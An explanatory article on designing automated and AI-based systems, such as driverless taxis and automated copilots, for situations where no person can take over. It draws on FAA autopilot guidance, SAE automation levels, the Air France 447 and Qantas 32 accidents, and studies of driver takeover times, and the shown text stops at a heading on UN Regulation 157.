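# Designing AI-based systems for unexpected situations when no person can take over

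## Background: how automation relies on a person to take over

In a takeover fallback, a person takes control when automation fails or meets conditions that its designers did not plan for. Airliners rely on their pilots for this, and cars that steer and brake themselves usually rely on the driver. Engineers can then automate the ordinary part of a task and leave the rest to someone who can improvise. A driverless taxi has nobody aboard to take over, so its engineers must decide in advance how it will behave in situations that none of them has thought of. A common argument in safety engineering is that the requirements for such a system, particularly one built with artificial intelligence (AI), must therefore cover a wider range of inputs and conditions than those for conventional automation. Judging that argument requires knowing how much conventional automation depends on the person, and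 the airliner autopilot is a well-documented example.

### What an autopilot does, and when it stops

An autopilot moves an airplane's control surfaces to hold a heading, climb to a chosen altitude or follow a stored route. The crew selects the mode, and the autopilot makes the continuous small corrections. Autothrust manages engine power. In *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), its guidance to manufacturers on getting these systems approved, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes their purpose as assisting the crew by reducing its workload and helping it fly a more accurate path. On an ordinary flight, they can do nearly all the flying. John Hansman of MIT told Keith Button of *Aerospace America*, an aviation magazine, that the pilot of an A320 or a 787 can press a button at the end of the runway and leave the controls alone until the airplane rolls out after landing, provided the path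 is defined beforehand. This is a slight exaggeration, since crews normally fly the takeoff by hand. Hansman was worried about what happens in a crisis.

A pilot can switch off the autopilot by pressing a button on the control wheel or by pushing hard against the wheel; on some aircraft types, 25 pounds of force is enough. The autopilot can also disconnect without a command. *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect*, a guide for flight crews, lists causes including a failed air data computer, a jammed control surface, an internal fault and activation of the stick shaker, which warns of a stall. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after ice crystals had probably disrupted the airspeed readings.

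When the autopilot disengages, a pilot has to take over at once, so the FAA requires a visual and an audible warning to each pilot, distinct from every other cockpit warning. It also limits how much disengagement may disturb the flight path. In normal conditions the disturbance must be slight. In severe turbulence or with an engine out, it may be larger, but the crew must be able to recover without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

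Taking over can be difficult when the autopilot has been masking a problem. If ice builds up on one wing, for example, the autopilot counters the roll with a steady opposite command, so the airplane flies level and the crew may notice nothing. If the autopilot disengages when that command is near the limit of its authority, the correction stops and the airplane rolls, which may surprise the pilot. *AC 25.1329-1C* therefore recommends, under the heading "Bark before Bite", an alert well before that point.

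The tests also account for the time a pilot takes to react. The FAA advises that after recognising a simulated failure, the test pilot should wait three seconds before reacting in climb, cruise or descent, and one second on approach. The manufacturer may assume no delay when landing below about 80 feet, or while the pilot is steering by hand through the autopilot, as some designs allow. The regulation behind this advice, *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR (the online code of US federal rules), forbids the system to create hazardous deviations in the flight path, assuming the pilot begins to correct them within a reasonable time.

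When a pilot is there to take over, a manufacturer can leave a good deal out of the autopilot. The autopilot does not have to recover the airplane from unusual attitudes outside the normal flight envelope (the range of speeds and attitudes for ordinary flying) unless the manufacturer has made that part of its function. It also does not have to handle every loss of speed. On an approach to landing, the engines may give too little thrust to hold both the flight path and the speed. Under one design that the FAA accepts, the autopilot then keeps to the path while the airplane slows, gives an alert at a set minimum speed, and disengages. The pilot has to add thrust and fly back to the path by hand, so this design would not work in an airplane without a pilot.

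### Design time and run time

Engineers distinguish design time, when they specify, build and get approval for a system, from run time, when it operates. For a conventional safety-critical system, they do nearly all their reasoning about danger at design time. Mykel Kochenderfer, an aeronautics researcher at Stanford, described the difficulty to Button as "committing to the program that you write before you experience all the variability" of the real world.

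The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes how a manufacturer can get an airliner system through this stage. It classes a system as conventional if its function, technology and intended use all closely resemble those of approved systems already in common use. The manufacturer first identifies the failure conditions, which are the ways failures or errors could affect the airplane and the people in or near it, and grades each by its worst effects. The grade determines how often the condition may occur. A major condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The limit is on the order of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition, which could seriously injure or kill a few people, and 10⁻⁹, or about once in a billion flight hours, for a catastrophic one, which would cause multiple deaths. No single failure may cause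 a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. The manufacturer then shows by analysis, backed where necessary by ground, flight or simulator tests, that the design meets these limits.

The same document limits the conditions in which equipment has to work. These are the whole normal operating envelope in the airplane's flight manual and the outside conditions that the airplane can reasonably be expected to meet, such as turbulence, lightning and precipitation. The severity levels of those outside conditions are "limited to those established by certification standards and precedence". For autopilots, *AC 25.1329-1C* has tables of normal conditions (including moderate turbulence and most icing), rare normal conditions (including severe turbulence, wind shear and ice on one side only) and non-normal conditions (including a failed engine or a large fuel imbalance). If the autopilot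 cannot operate safely in one of these conditions, the manufacturer can write a limitation into the flight manual, and the crew is then responsible for observing it.

The FAA presents its tables as examples and states that they do not define every condition an airplane may meet. Fail-safe design, the philosophy behind the rules, includes margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance, a disciplined process for checking that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. The method still starts from conditions and faults that somebody has identified and adds some margin for the others.

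The crew has a curious place in all this. If the safety analysis depends on a pilot's response, the manufacturer must verify that the warning really appears, that pilots will recognise it, and that they have a reasonable prospect of responding correctly in time. Once those checks succeed and the workload is tolerable, the FAA lets the manufacturer count the response as done. It does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. A hydraulic pump therefore enters the calculation with a failure rate, and the pilot enters it without one. (The manufacturer must still consider the mistakes that crews could reasonably make, and change the task or the system if the response asks too much.)

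In several industries, work at design time produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument holds only as far as the real environment matches its description.

### Where a system works and what it must survive

Engineers of automated vehicles describe that environment with an operational design domain, the stated conditions, such as place, weather, speed and traffic, in which the system is meant to operate. A taxi service's domain might be one city centre, on roads with a limit of 50 km/h, in any weather milder than snow.

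The design envelope is the range of inputs and conditions in which the system must stay safe, including those outside the domain where it is meant to work. Designers may know some of these conditions only imprecisely. For instance, they may know that rain lowers the grip of a road but not by how much on a given street. The taxi's envelope would have to include a snow shower that the forecast missed, a radar that fails at a junction, and a mattress in the road. The operator does not intend the taxi to carry passengers through snow, but the taxi must do something safe when snow begins to fall.

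Under definitions shared by the standards bodies ISO and SAE International, an automated driving system may operate temporarily outside the domain it was designed for while it responds to having left that domain. Similarly, in what the FAA calls "rare normal conditions", the agency expects an autopilot to behave safely and predictably during momentary excursions beyond the normal flight envelope.

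The range of situations an envelope must cover depends partly on the surroundings. An environment is open if nobody can list all its possible situations in advance. A public street is open because anyone may walk into it carrying anything, while a fenced factory cell is much closer to closed. Restricting a system to a narrow domain within an open environment rules out many situations, but something nobody has recorded can still happen on a quiet street on a dry day.

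### The six levels of driving automation

SAE's J3016 is the standard account of who does what in automated cars. ISO and SAE jointly published a technically equivalent version as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). It defines six levels of automation, which are more useful as a guide to who responds when the automation cannot cope than as the scale of cleverness people often take them for. SAE calls this response the fallback and gave it a separate column in its early summary sheet, *Automated driving*.

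| Level | SAE's name | Who responds when the automation cannot cope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The driver, who is doing all the driving |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The driver, who does part of the driving and supervises the rest |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The driver, who supervises both steering and speed |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | A user who need not watch the road but must answer a request to take over |
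| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system, within its operational design domain |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system, with no such limit on its domain |

Up to Level 2, the driver has to notice a problem as well as deal with it. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its domain, including monitoring the road, and issues a request to intervene when it reaches a limit. It must then be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds". In one of the taxonomy's examples, a radar fails, and the car slows down but keeps driving while the user gets ready to take over. Not every problem triggers a request, though. If a tyre bursts, the user should feel it and take over unprompted.

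At Level 4, no person needs to take over. A driverless vehicle with a serious fault might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for help. It would then be in what the taxonomy calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. A passenger may take over if the design allows it, but the designers may rule this out for safety reasons.

*Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, presented by Levasseur Tellis of Ford, describes a study that six carmakers began in 2013. It illustrates the change with one example, in which a car driving itself through a traffic jam comes upon debris that lies outside its domain. At Level 2, the system need not recognise the debris, because the driver is watching. A Level 3 system must recognise that it is nearing its limits early enough to bring back a driver who was doing something else. A Level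 4 system must find a safe place and stop there, and it should keep control if handing over would be dangerous. The carmakers thought that Levels 3 and 4 needed the same sensing, except that a Level 3 system does not have to find the safe place. They also noted that getting an inattentive driver back into the task still required "invention".

A car could drive equally well at Level 3 or Level 4. The levels differ in whether its designers may count on a person to take over. Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder beside them. They remain at Level 3 because Level 4 requires the system to handle its own fallback, such as pulling over, whenever one is needed in the conditions it is designed for.

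The levels describe the role that the design gives to each party, which may differ from what people do. For example, a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver by definition. The safety researcher Koopman pointed out in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) that J3016 is not a safety standard, and judged that a Level 2 or 3 vehicle that met only its minimum requirements would be unlikely to be safe. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between the clarity that J3016 offers and what its users understand, but also concluded that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise.

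### Automated, autonomous and AI-based

The terms "automated", "autonomous" and "AI-based" are often used together but mean different things. A system is automated if it performs a task that a person would otherwise perform. It is autonomous, in the sense that matters for takeover, if it also handles its own difficulties without needing a person to step in. SAE discourages the word "autonomous" for vehicles and uses its levels of driving automation instead. An AI-based system has learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from fitting them to data rather than from rules written by an engineer.

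These properties can occur in different combinations. A conventional autopilot is automated but neither autonomous nor AI-based. A Level 2 car that detects lane markings with a neural network is AI-based but depends constantly on its driver. A train that runs without staff under hand-written control logic is autonomous but not AI-based. SAE's level definitions do not depend on how the software was developed, so a Level 4 system may or may not be AI-based.

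Button describes two projects whose engineers define AI differently. Kochenderfer's group works out decision strategies from a mathematical model before the flight so that it can validate them in advance, and calls the result AI although the method does not depend on learned components. NASA's Learn-to-Fly software starts with no aerodynamic model of the airplane and builds one from data collected during the flight. In a test in Virginia, it levelled an unstable model airplane in under two seconds, moments after a human pilot had tried by remote control and failed. Eugene Heim, one of the project's leaders, does not consider the software AI because it has no high-level function to manage the mission. By the definition above, it does have a learned component, which would not yet be in its final form when a regulator had to approve it.

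## The argument for a wider design envelope, premise by premise

If automation can leave awkward situations to a pilot or a driver, then taking that person away seems to oblige the designers to deal with those situations themselves. Several engineers have made versions of this argument. In numbered steps, it runs:

1. Engineers design conventional automation for the situations they have identified, and leave the rest to people.
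2. People resolve many of the situations left to them.
3. An autonomous system meets such situations with nobody able to act in time.
4. If nobody will handle a situation at run time, the design must handle it.
5. Therefore, an autonomous system needs a wider design envelope than conventional automation that does the same job.

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) give a short version of the argument in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, before describing their experiment in generating test scenarios. They write that once AI replaces people, engineers can "no longer rely on a suitably qualified human" to respond safely to unusual situations. Engineers must instead argue that the system will meet its safety standards on its own, throughout its life, under all anticipated operating conditions. They add that in an open environment, the work shifts towards novel inputs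 and unexpected situations.

That is a bigger step than it looks. Engineers can write a requirement for a condition they have anticipated, but they cannot write one that names a situation nobody has thought of. Much of the difficulty in the argument comes from failing to keep these two cases separate.

### What conventional design leaves to people

*System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) describes the division of labour in premise 1 as standard practice for critical systems. Designers analyse potentially dangerous situations in detail, identify those the system can handle, and leave the rest to human operators. They then design for the worst case in the situations the system handles, often by adding redundant equipment. Sifakis thinks this tends to produce over-engineered systems that are expensive to build and run.

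"All the rest" includes both familiar situations, such as the approach with too little thrust, which the FAA lets a manufacturer leave to the pilot, and situations nobody has thought of. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that there will always be situations of the second kind. People will invent new objects after the system is in service, and operators will take it to places its developers never considered. Ordinary events will combine in more ways than any tool can analyse, and attackers will look for what the developers overlooked. Marron and colleagues also mention that developers sometimes skip unlikely events to save time and money, because they expect people nearby to help.

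Premise 2 is that leaving things to people often works. *Expecting the Unexpected* opens with a television picture from Japan in 2011, in which motorists meet a tsunami wave, make U-turns and drive away. They managed this even though no traffic rule covers it. Some probably never saw the wave and turned round because everyone else was doing so.

*Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (2022) gives a more general account, in which automation and written procedures both work well inside a "validity space" of known or expected conditions. Outside it, their rigidity quickly leads to instability, and people have to solve the problem with whatever knowledge and skill they have. The paper treats a written procedure as a way of automating people, so a pilot who can only follow the checklist is in much the same position as the autopilot. Premise 2 therefore depends on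 having people who can do more than follow a checklist. The word "many" in the premise is also imprecise, and the number matters a great deal.

### Nobody able to act in time

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* lists five major problem areas, and the first is ["driver out of the loop"]. John Rushby of SRI International describes more precisely what the missing person used to do, using aviation as his example, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* (2018). He complains that current automation "gives up when things get difficult" and hands the problem to the pilot without warning, whereas two human pilots would at least hand over formally by saying "your airplane" and "my airplane". His principle for more autonomous systems is "never give up".

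*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA that Rushby co-wrote, applies the principle to an airliner with one pilot and an automated copilot. The pilot may be fighting a cockpit fire just when conventional automation would disconnect. The automated copilot would then have to keep flying, even in conditions for which it isn't certified and couldn't be. So premise 3 can be true even with a qualified pilot on board, if that pilot is too busy to take over.

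Alves and colleagues point out that the safety analysis of many present systems rests on the implicit assumption that disconnecting is safe. That suits a "fail-stop" design, which shuts down when something goes wrong. If no pilot is free to take over, the system has to be "fail-operational", or able to keep working after a failure. It also has to work for longer. At present, an analysis may count only the few minutes of a landing as the period when a failure would be critical. If that period were three minutes, extending it to a whole ten-hour flight would multiply the exposure by 200.

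According to *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022), increasingly autonomous systems differ from mere automation in that they never give up. The paper also accepts that people must stay substantially involved wherever the autonomy is not yet reliable enough.

Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021) go further in that direction in *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, which compares conventional automation with AI-based autonomy. The first half of the comparison fits the argument well. Conventional automation performs well-defined tasks by fixed rules, and an operator has to step in for tasks it was not designed for. AI-based systems may cope with some situations that nobody fully anticipated, although their output may also be unexpected, and Xu and colleagues caution that some of these abilities depend on future technology. But they write that both kinds of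 system require human intervention and that a human "must be the ultimate decision maker".

This would conflict with premise 3 only if it described how all such systems work, and a driverless taxi doesn't work that way. It makes more sense as advice about what to build. Anyone who follows the advice strictly won't build the system in premise 3, so they don't need the conclusion. Even if they follow it, having the final say is of little use to a person who needs ten seconds to understand a situation that will be over in two seconds.

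### What "handled by design" can mean

Premise 4 is straightforward for a familiar situation, because somebody writes a requirement and the engineers meet it. Some familiar situations are still awkward. When Air France Flight 447 lost its airspeed readings, the recommended procedure was to hold pitch and thrust constant. Alves and colleagues think an automated copilot could offer to do the same, and perhaps do slightly better by using old air data and current groundspeed. But a jet at cruising altitude has little margin between flying too slowly and too fast, and there is no safe way to fly it without airspeed. Their other example is United Flight 232, which lost all its hydraulics in 1989. The pilots controlled the airplane by varying engine thrust. A computer could be programmed to do this too, but nobody could certify that as safe either.

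These cases fit poorly with the conclusion, because engineers cannot extend the design envelope to a condition in which no response can be shown to be safe. There, "never give up" requires the best available response. Alves and colleagues therefore recommend different certification requirements for such emergencies.

Designers can provide a general response to situations nobody has foreseen. Marron and colleagues suggest rules such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Separate definitions would specify which sensor data count as "not understood" and what slowing down means for each machine. A car on a highway would reduce its speed, while a delivery robot on a factory floor might stop at once. Designers could write such a rule without foreseeing the tsunami, but they would need to foresee how the car's failure to interpret it would show up in the data. If the software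 classified the wave as wet road with high confidence, the rule would not apply.

The alternative is to add situations to the list as they turn up. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* warns that simply repeating a cycle of testing, failing and patching will not be enough to deploy safe vehicles at scale. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, show why with the modest example of a robot that parks cars. They ask whether it would notice a child left on the back seat or a pet asleep under the next car. Engineers can add both cases to the requirements once someone has raised them, but customers and regulators will also want to trust the robot in cases that nobody has raised. Harel and colleagues think much of this problem would remain even if the robot contained no machine learning.

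Sifakis draws a stronger conclusion in his 2018 paper. He argues that even if cars needed no more automation than aircraft, roads are too open for anyone to predict every bad situation in advance. He would therefore stop trying to guarantee trustworthiness at design time and rely partly on controllers that monitor the system and correct it as it runs. In effect, he accepts the problem described in the first three premises but rewrites the fourth.

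### A formula for the harm rate

A simple formula shows how much work each premise does:

harm rate = L × (1 − h) × q

L is the rate at which the system meets situations outside its design envelope, h is the chance that a person recovers from one, and q is the chance that an unhandled one causes harm. Premise 1 is that L is above zero, premise 2 is that h is high, and premise 3 is that h falls to zero when the person is removed.

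In an invented example, a vehicle meets a situation outside its envelope once in 10,000 hours. A driver recovers from 99 in 100 such situations, and one in ten of the rest causes harm. The harm rate is then 1/10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1, or once in 10 million hours. Without the driver, h is zero and the rate rises to once in 100,000 hours. To restore the original harm rate by changing L alone, the engineers must cut L a hundredfold, to once in a million hours.

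The hundredfold comes entirely from h. With the same L and q, other values give very different results:

| Chance that a person recovers (h) | Harm rate with the person | Cut in L needed to keep that rate without the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 200,000 hours | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 1 in 1 million hours | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 1 in 10 million hours | 100 times |
| 0.999 | 1 in 100 million hours | 1,000 times |

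If people are poor at taking over, losing them costs little, and the argument asks for only a slightly wider envelope. (This assumes that the aim is to match the old harm rate. If a regulator sets a fixed limit instead, the new design has to meet it however good or bad the drivers were.)

The car industry has a similar formula in ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise from gaps in the specification or limits of performance rather than from faults. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains the version in the standard's annex. The formula multiplies the rate of a hazardous behaviour, such as braking for no reason, by the chance that the circumstances make harm possible, the chance that the situation is then uncontrollable, and the chance that the result is severe enough to count. Engineers can rearrange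 it to find how often the behaviour can be allowed to occur.

If the chance that the situation is uncontrollable rises from 0.01 to 1, the permitted rate falls a hundredfold, as L did in the example, and the testing required grows by the same factor. Under the standard's sample method, showing with 95% confidence that a behaviour occurs less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of driving without seeing it. Showing that it occurs less than once in a million hours takes about 3 million.

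Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, find several faults in the standard's formula, and most of them apply to the simpler one too. Different behaviours can lead to the same harm, so engineers have to add up their contributions. The probabilities also depend on the system. One of their examples is ice falling from a truck, which is a greater risk for a car that prefers highways because it spends more time behind trucks. An automated car may therefore have a different L from a human driver on the same trip, simply because it takes another route.

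Averages can also mislead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine in ten of the situations are mild. Drivers always recover from these, and only 1% would do harm if unhandled. In the remaining tenth, drivers recover 90% of the time, and 91% would do harm if unhandled. The averages are still h = 0.99 and q = 0.1, but the harm rate with a driver is about once in 1.1 million hours, nine times the rate the formula gave. Removing the driver multiplies the harm rate by 11 instead of 100. To find out how much the person was contributing, engineers need to know how well people handle the dangerous situations specifically.

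### The missing premise

In the example, widening the envelope to cut L was only one way to restore the old rate. The standard defines controllability by the reactions of the people involved, but Putze and colleagues point towards another way when they propose also counting the system itself as a contributor. A machine fallback that dealt safely with 99 in 100 of the situations would replace the driver exactly, with L unchanged. A remote assistant would bring h back above zero, at least for situations that allow time for a call. The operator could also narrow the domain. A taxi that doesn't run in winter will meet fewer snow showers, even though its software is no better at dealing with them. Driving more slowly would probably reduce q.

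These measures can be combined. If a narrower domain cuts L to a fifth, a machine fallback handles 90% of the remaining situations, and a remote assistant resolves half of those the fallback cannot handle, the total reduction is 5 × 10 × 2, or a hundredfold. The figure for the assistant is doubtful, because a situation the fallback cannot handle may well be hard for the assistant too.

So the conclusion does not follow from the four premises. It needs a fifth, roughly that the harm rate must stay within some limit and that the other measures cannot keep it there unless the envelope also widens. That premise is plausible for an airliner over an ocean, which cannot stop and may lose its data link, but much less so for a slow shuttle on a closed campus, which can nearly always stop.

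How strong the extra premise must be depends on what counts as widening the design envelope. In a modest sense, snow is inside the taxi's envelope even if the taxi only has to stop safely when snow begins. Most systems without a takeover fallback will need a wider envelope in this sense, and a good way of stopping may provide much of it. Showing that the taxi must keep driving through the snow would take a far stronger argument.

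Current guidance is close to the modest version. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) divide the safety case into a claim that the system is sufficiently safe in its defined operating context and a claim that it remains so outside that context, including after an unplanned excursion. To support the second claim, developers have to show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely and has a minimum risk strategy for when it is outside. They do not have to show that it can do its ordinary job there.

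### When removing the person makes the design easier

The formula also leaves out any harm that the person causes. Sifakis describes a system's autonomy as the product of the complexity of its environment, the complexity of its mission, and how far it works without human intervention. Design gets harder as the first two increase, but increasing the third, automation, "may sometimes ease the design problem".

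His remarks on Level 3 cars suggest one reason. The designers have to make the handover to a passive driver work. At Level 4 they can drop the handover, but they must add a way for the car to find a safe place to stop, which might be an easier problem than getting a person to take over.

In the example, with h at 0.99, the driver prevents harm about once in 100,000 hours. If confused or mistaken takeovers caused equally serious harm more often than that, removing the driver would make the vehicle safer even if its envelope stayed the same.

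### An excuse or a trap

Rushby supports giving automation an emergency mode, but warns that it "must not become a getout" or a trap.

The first worry is that if certification demands less of the automation in an emergency, a manufacturer has a reason to classify difficult conditions as emergencies. In the formula, this moves the situation out of the envelope and into L, where the manufacturer no longer has to show that its design is safe. Alves and colleagues want to keep strong certification for difficult cases that warrant it, but someone still has to decide which cases those are.

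The fallback mode might also start when nothing is wrong. Suppose it did so once in 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of these false starts did harm. False starts would then do harm once in a million hours, which is ten times the invented vehicle's total rate of harm with a driver. The vehicle would be more dangerous than it was with a driver, even if the mode handled every real emergency perfectly.

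Alves and colleagues suggest that an independent monitor, checking the flight against a simple model of safe flying, could provide assurance that the mode starts only when it should. They also propose that air traffic control treat an airplane in this mode as if its pilot had declared an emergency, and that the automation abandon the planned flight and land as soon as possible. That would at least make false starts hard to overlook, because each one would divert an airliner from its destination.

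## How well people take over when asked

The argument for a wider design envelope depends on how often people successfully take over when automation cannot handle a situation. Psychologists had reasons to expect problems with such takeovers long before carmakers began selling automated driving. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the best-known statement of those reasons, drawing mainly on industrial process plants and partly on flight decks.

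### What automation does to the person left in charge

Bainbridge saw that when designers automate everything they can, operators are left with an arbitrary set of tasks, often the hardest ones, and lose the easy work that used to give them practice.

She separated several kinds of loss, starting with manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Skill fades without use, so a veteran who has only been watching the automation may handle the plant like a beginner. A takeover also usually means that something is already wrong, so it calls for more skill than normal operation does.

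Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. In manually controlled plants, some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Watching for rare faults is hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can detect the faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

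Training helps only up to a point. Instructors can't simulate faults that nobody knows about, but they can teach general strategies and let trainees practise on events that are new to them. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely have to step in.

This complicates the harm-rate formula, in which L (how often the system meets situations outside its envelope) and h (the chance that a person recovers) are independent. If better automation cuts L tenfold but the lack of practice lowers h from 0.99 to 0.9, the chance of failing to recover rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, and the harm rate stays the same.

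Bainbridge based her argument on a handful of laboratory and industrial studies, and she did not measure how often takeovers fail. She wrote that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply her idea to their own field, arguing that its usual remedies, including training, procedures and automation, can worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

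### Two airliners, with four minutes and with two hours

Air France Flight 447 is the standard example of a failed takeover. The *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, reconstructs it almost second by second.

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. At 02:10:05 UTC, the autopilot disconnected after ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes that measure airspeed. The autothrust then disconnected too, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the airplane climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, losing speed.

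From 02:10:51, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The airspeed readings had become valid again within about a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, but by then the airplane was stalling. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection and could not work out what was happening either. The stall warning made this harder because it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. The airplane hit the sea at 02:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

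The sensor fault was temporary, and the recommended response was to hold pitch and thrust. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the causes the bureau listed included "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". Neither copilot had trained in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Flying's *The Final Chapter* observed that the bureau traced almost all the events behind the crash to crew training and expectations. This is close to what Bainbridge had predicted, including the lack of practice and the lack of time to understand the situation.

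The BEA also looked at more than a dozen earlier cases when airplanes of the same family lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews kept control, so the accident does not show that pilots usually fail at this.

The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had more damage to deal with and far more time. *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2013) describes how an engine burst on 4 November 2010 as the airplane climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. Debris damaged the structure and many of the systems. The crew worked through many failures and landed safely back at Changi Airport.

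The pilots first levelled off, and the autopilot kept flying while they diagnosed the damage. They then flew a holding pattern and worked through the procedures for the messages on their displays, which took about 50 minutes, according to the ATSB. Five pilots were in the cockpit instead of the usual three, because two check captains were on board. The Flight Safety Foundation says the second officer walked through the cabin to inspect the damage and passengers pointed out what they could see from their windows. One sign of trouble was a trail of fuel about half a metre wide. The airplane landed almost two hours after the engine failed.

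Both flights are famous for their outcomes, so they are weak evidence of how often crews recover in general. But the contrast between them fits Bainbridge's remark about time pressure. On Qantas 32, the automation kept control while the crew diagnosed the fault, whereas on Air France 447 two pilots had to diagnose the fault and fly by hand at once.

### What the experiments in cars measure

Researchers have tested takeovers in cars hundreds of times, mostly in simulators. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself while the participant reads or watches a video. Then an alert sounds, for example because two crashed vehicles are blocking the lane. The researchers measure how long the participant takes to steer or brake, commonly defined as turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down.

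Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 sets of conditions, the average of the mean takeover times was 2.72 seconds, with individual means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. This range is less alarming given how much the tasks differed in urgency. In one experiment near the bottom of the range, people had to brake for a bright red stop sign, while in the experiment at the top they had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

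Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences:

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no other task* | 1.19 s slower |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
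| Receiving a request to take over instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Request with sound instead of a visual one only* | 1.41 s faster |

*Five or fewer studies.

The time budget in the first row is the time between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. When drivers have more time, they use it to check the mirrors or adjust their posture, so a slow takeover may be a careful one. The effect of repetition matters more for rare events, because most of the studies tested the same people several times, whereas a driver on the road might receive one urgent request in a year.

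In other ways, too, the average probably flatters drivers. A participant who never responds has no takeover time, so the mean leaves that person out. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. And crashes depend on the slowest drivers more than on the average one. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, make the same point about averages. They cite a study in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If individual times followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one in 12 of those drivers would need more than seven seconds to make a first input, and about one in 80 would need more than ten. (That study put no great urgency on the drivers, so some of them could presumably have been quicker.)

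A driver who has started to brake or steer may still not have the car under control. Zhang and colleagues warn that several experiments found fast but hazardous responses, with violent braking or steering, when time was short. In Sekadakis and Yannis's review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration, more wandering in the lane and a moderately higher crash rate. Haste may well cause some of this, but dangerous situations also make people react faster and crash more.

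The two meta-analyses disagree about some of the causes. Zhang and colleagues found that urgency made drivers faster and surrounding traffic made them slower. Sekadakis and Yannis report the opposite for both. The studies differ in how they define urgency and in what they ask drivers to do, so a designer could not safely take a correction factor from either.

Liang and colleagues reviewed experiments to estimate how much time drivers need in total to take over. Individual experiments recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. From a selection of them, the review calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average further buffer of 6 seconds, in which the driver can assess the situation and get the car under control. By these figures, most of a good time budget comes after the driver's first input. A budget can also be too long, because drivers may treat a very early request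 as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car should predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer, but they think the method needs more testing.

These findings show that h depends strongly on the time available, though they don't give a single value for it. They also show that a driver with only two or three seconds will often do little more than react by reflex.

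### The ten-second compromise in UN Regulation 157

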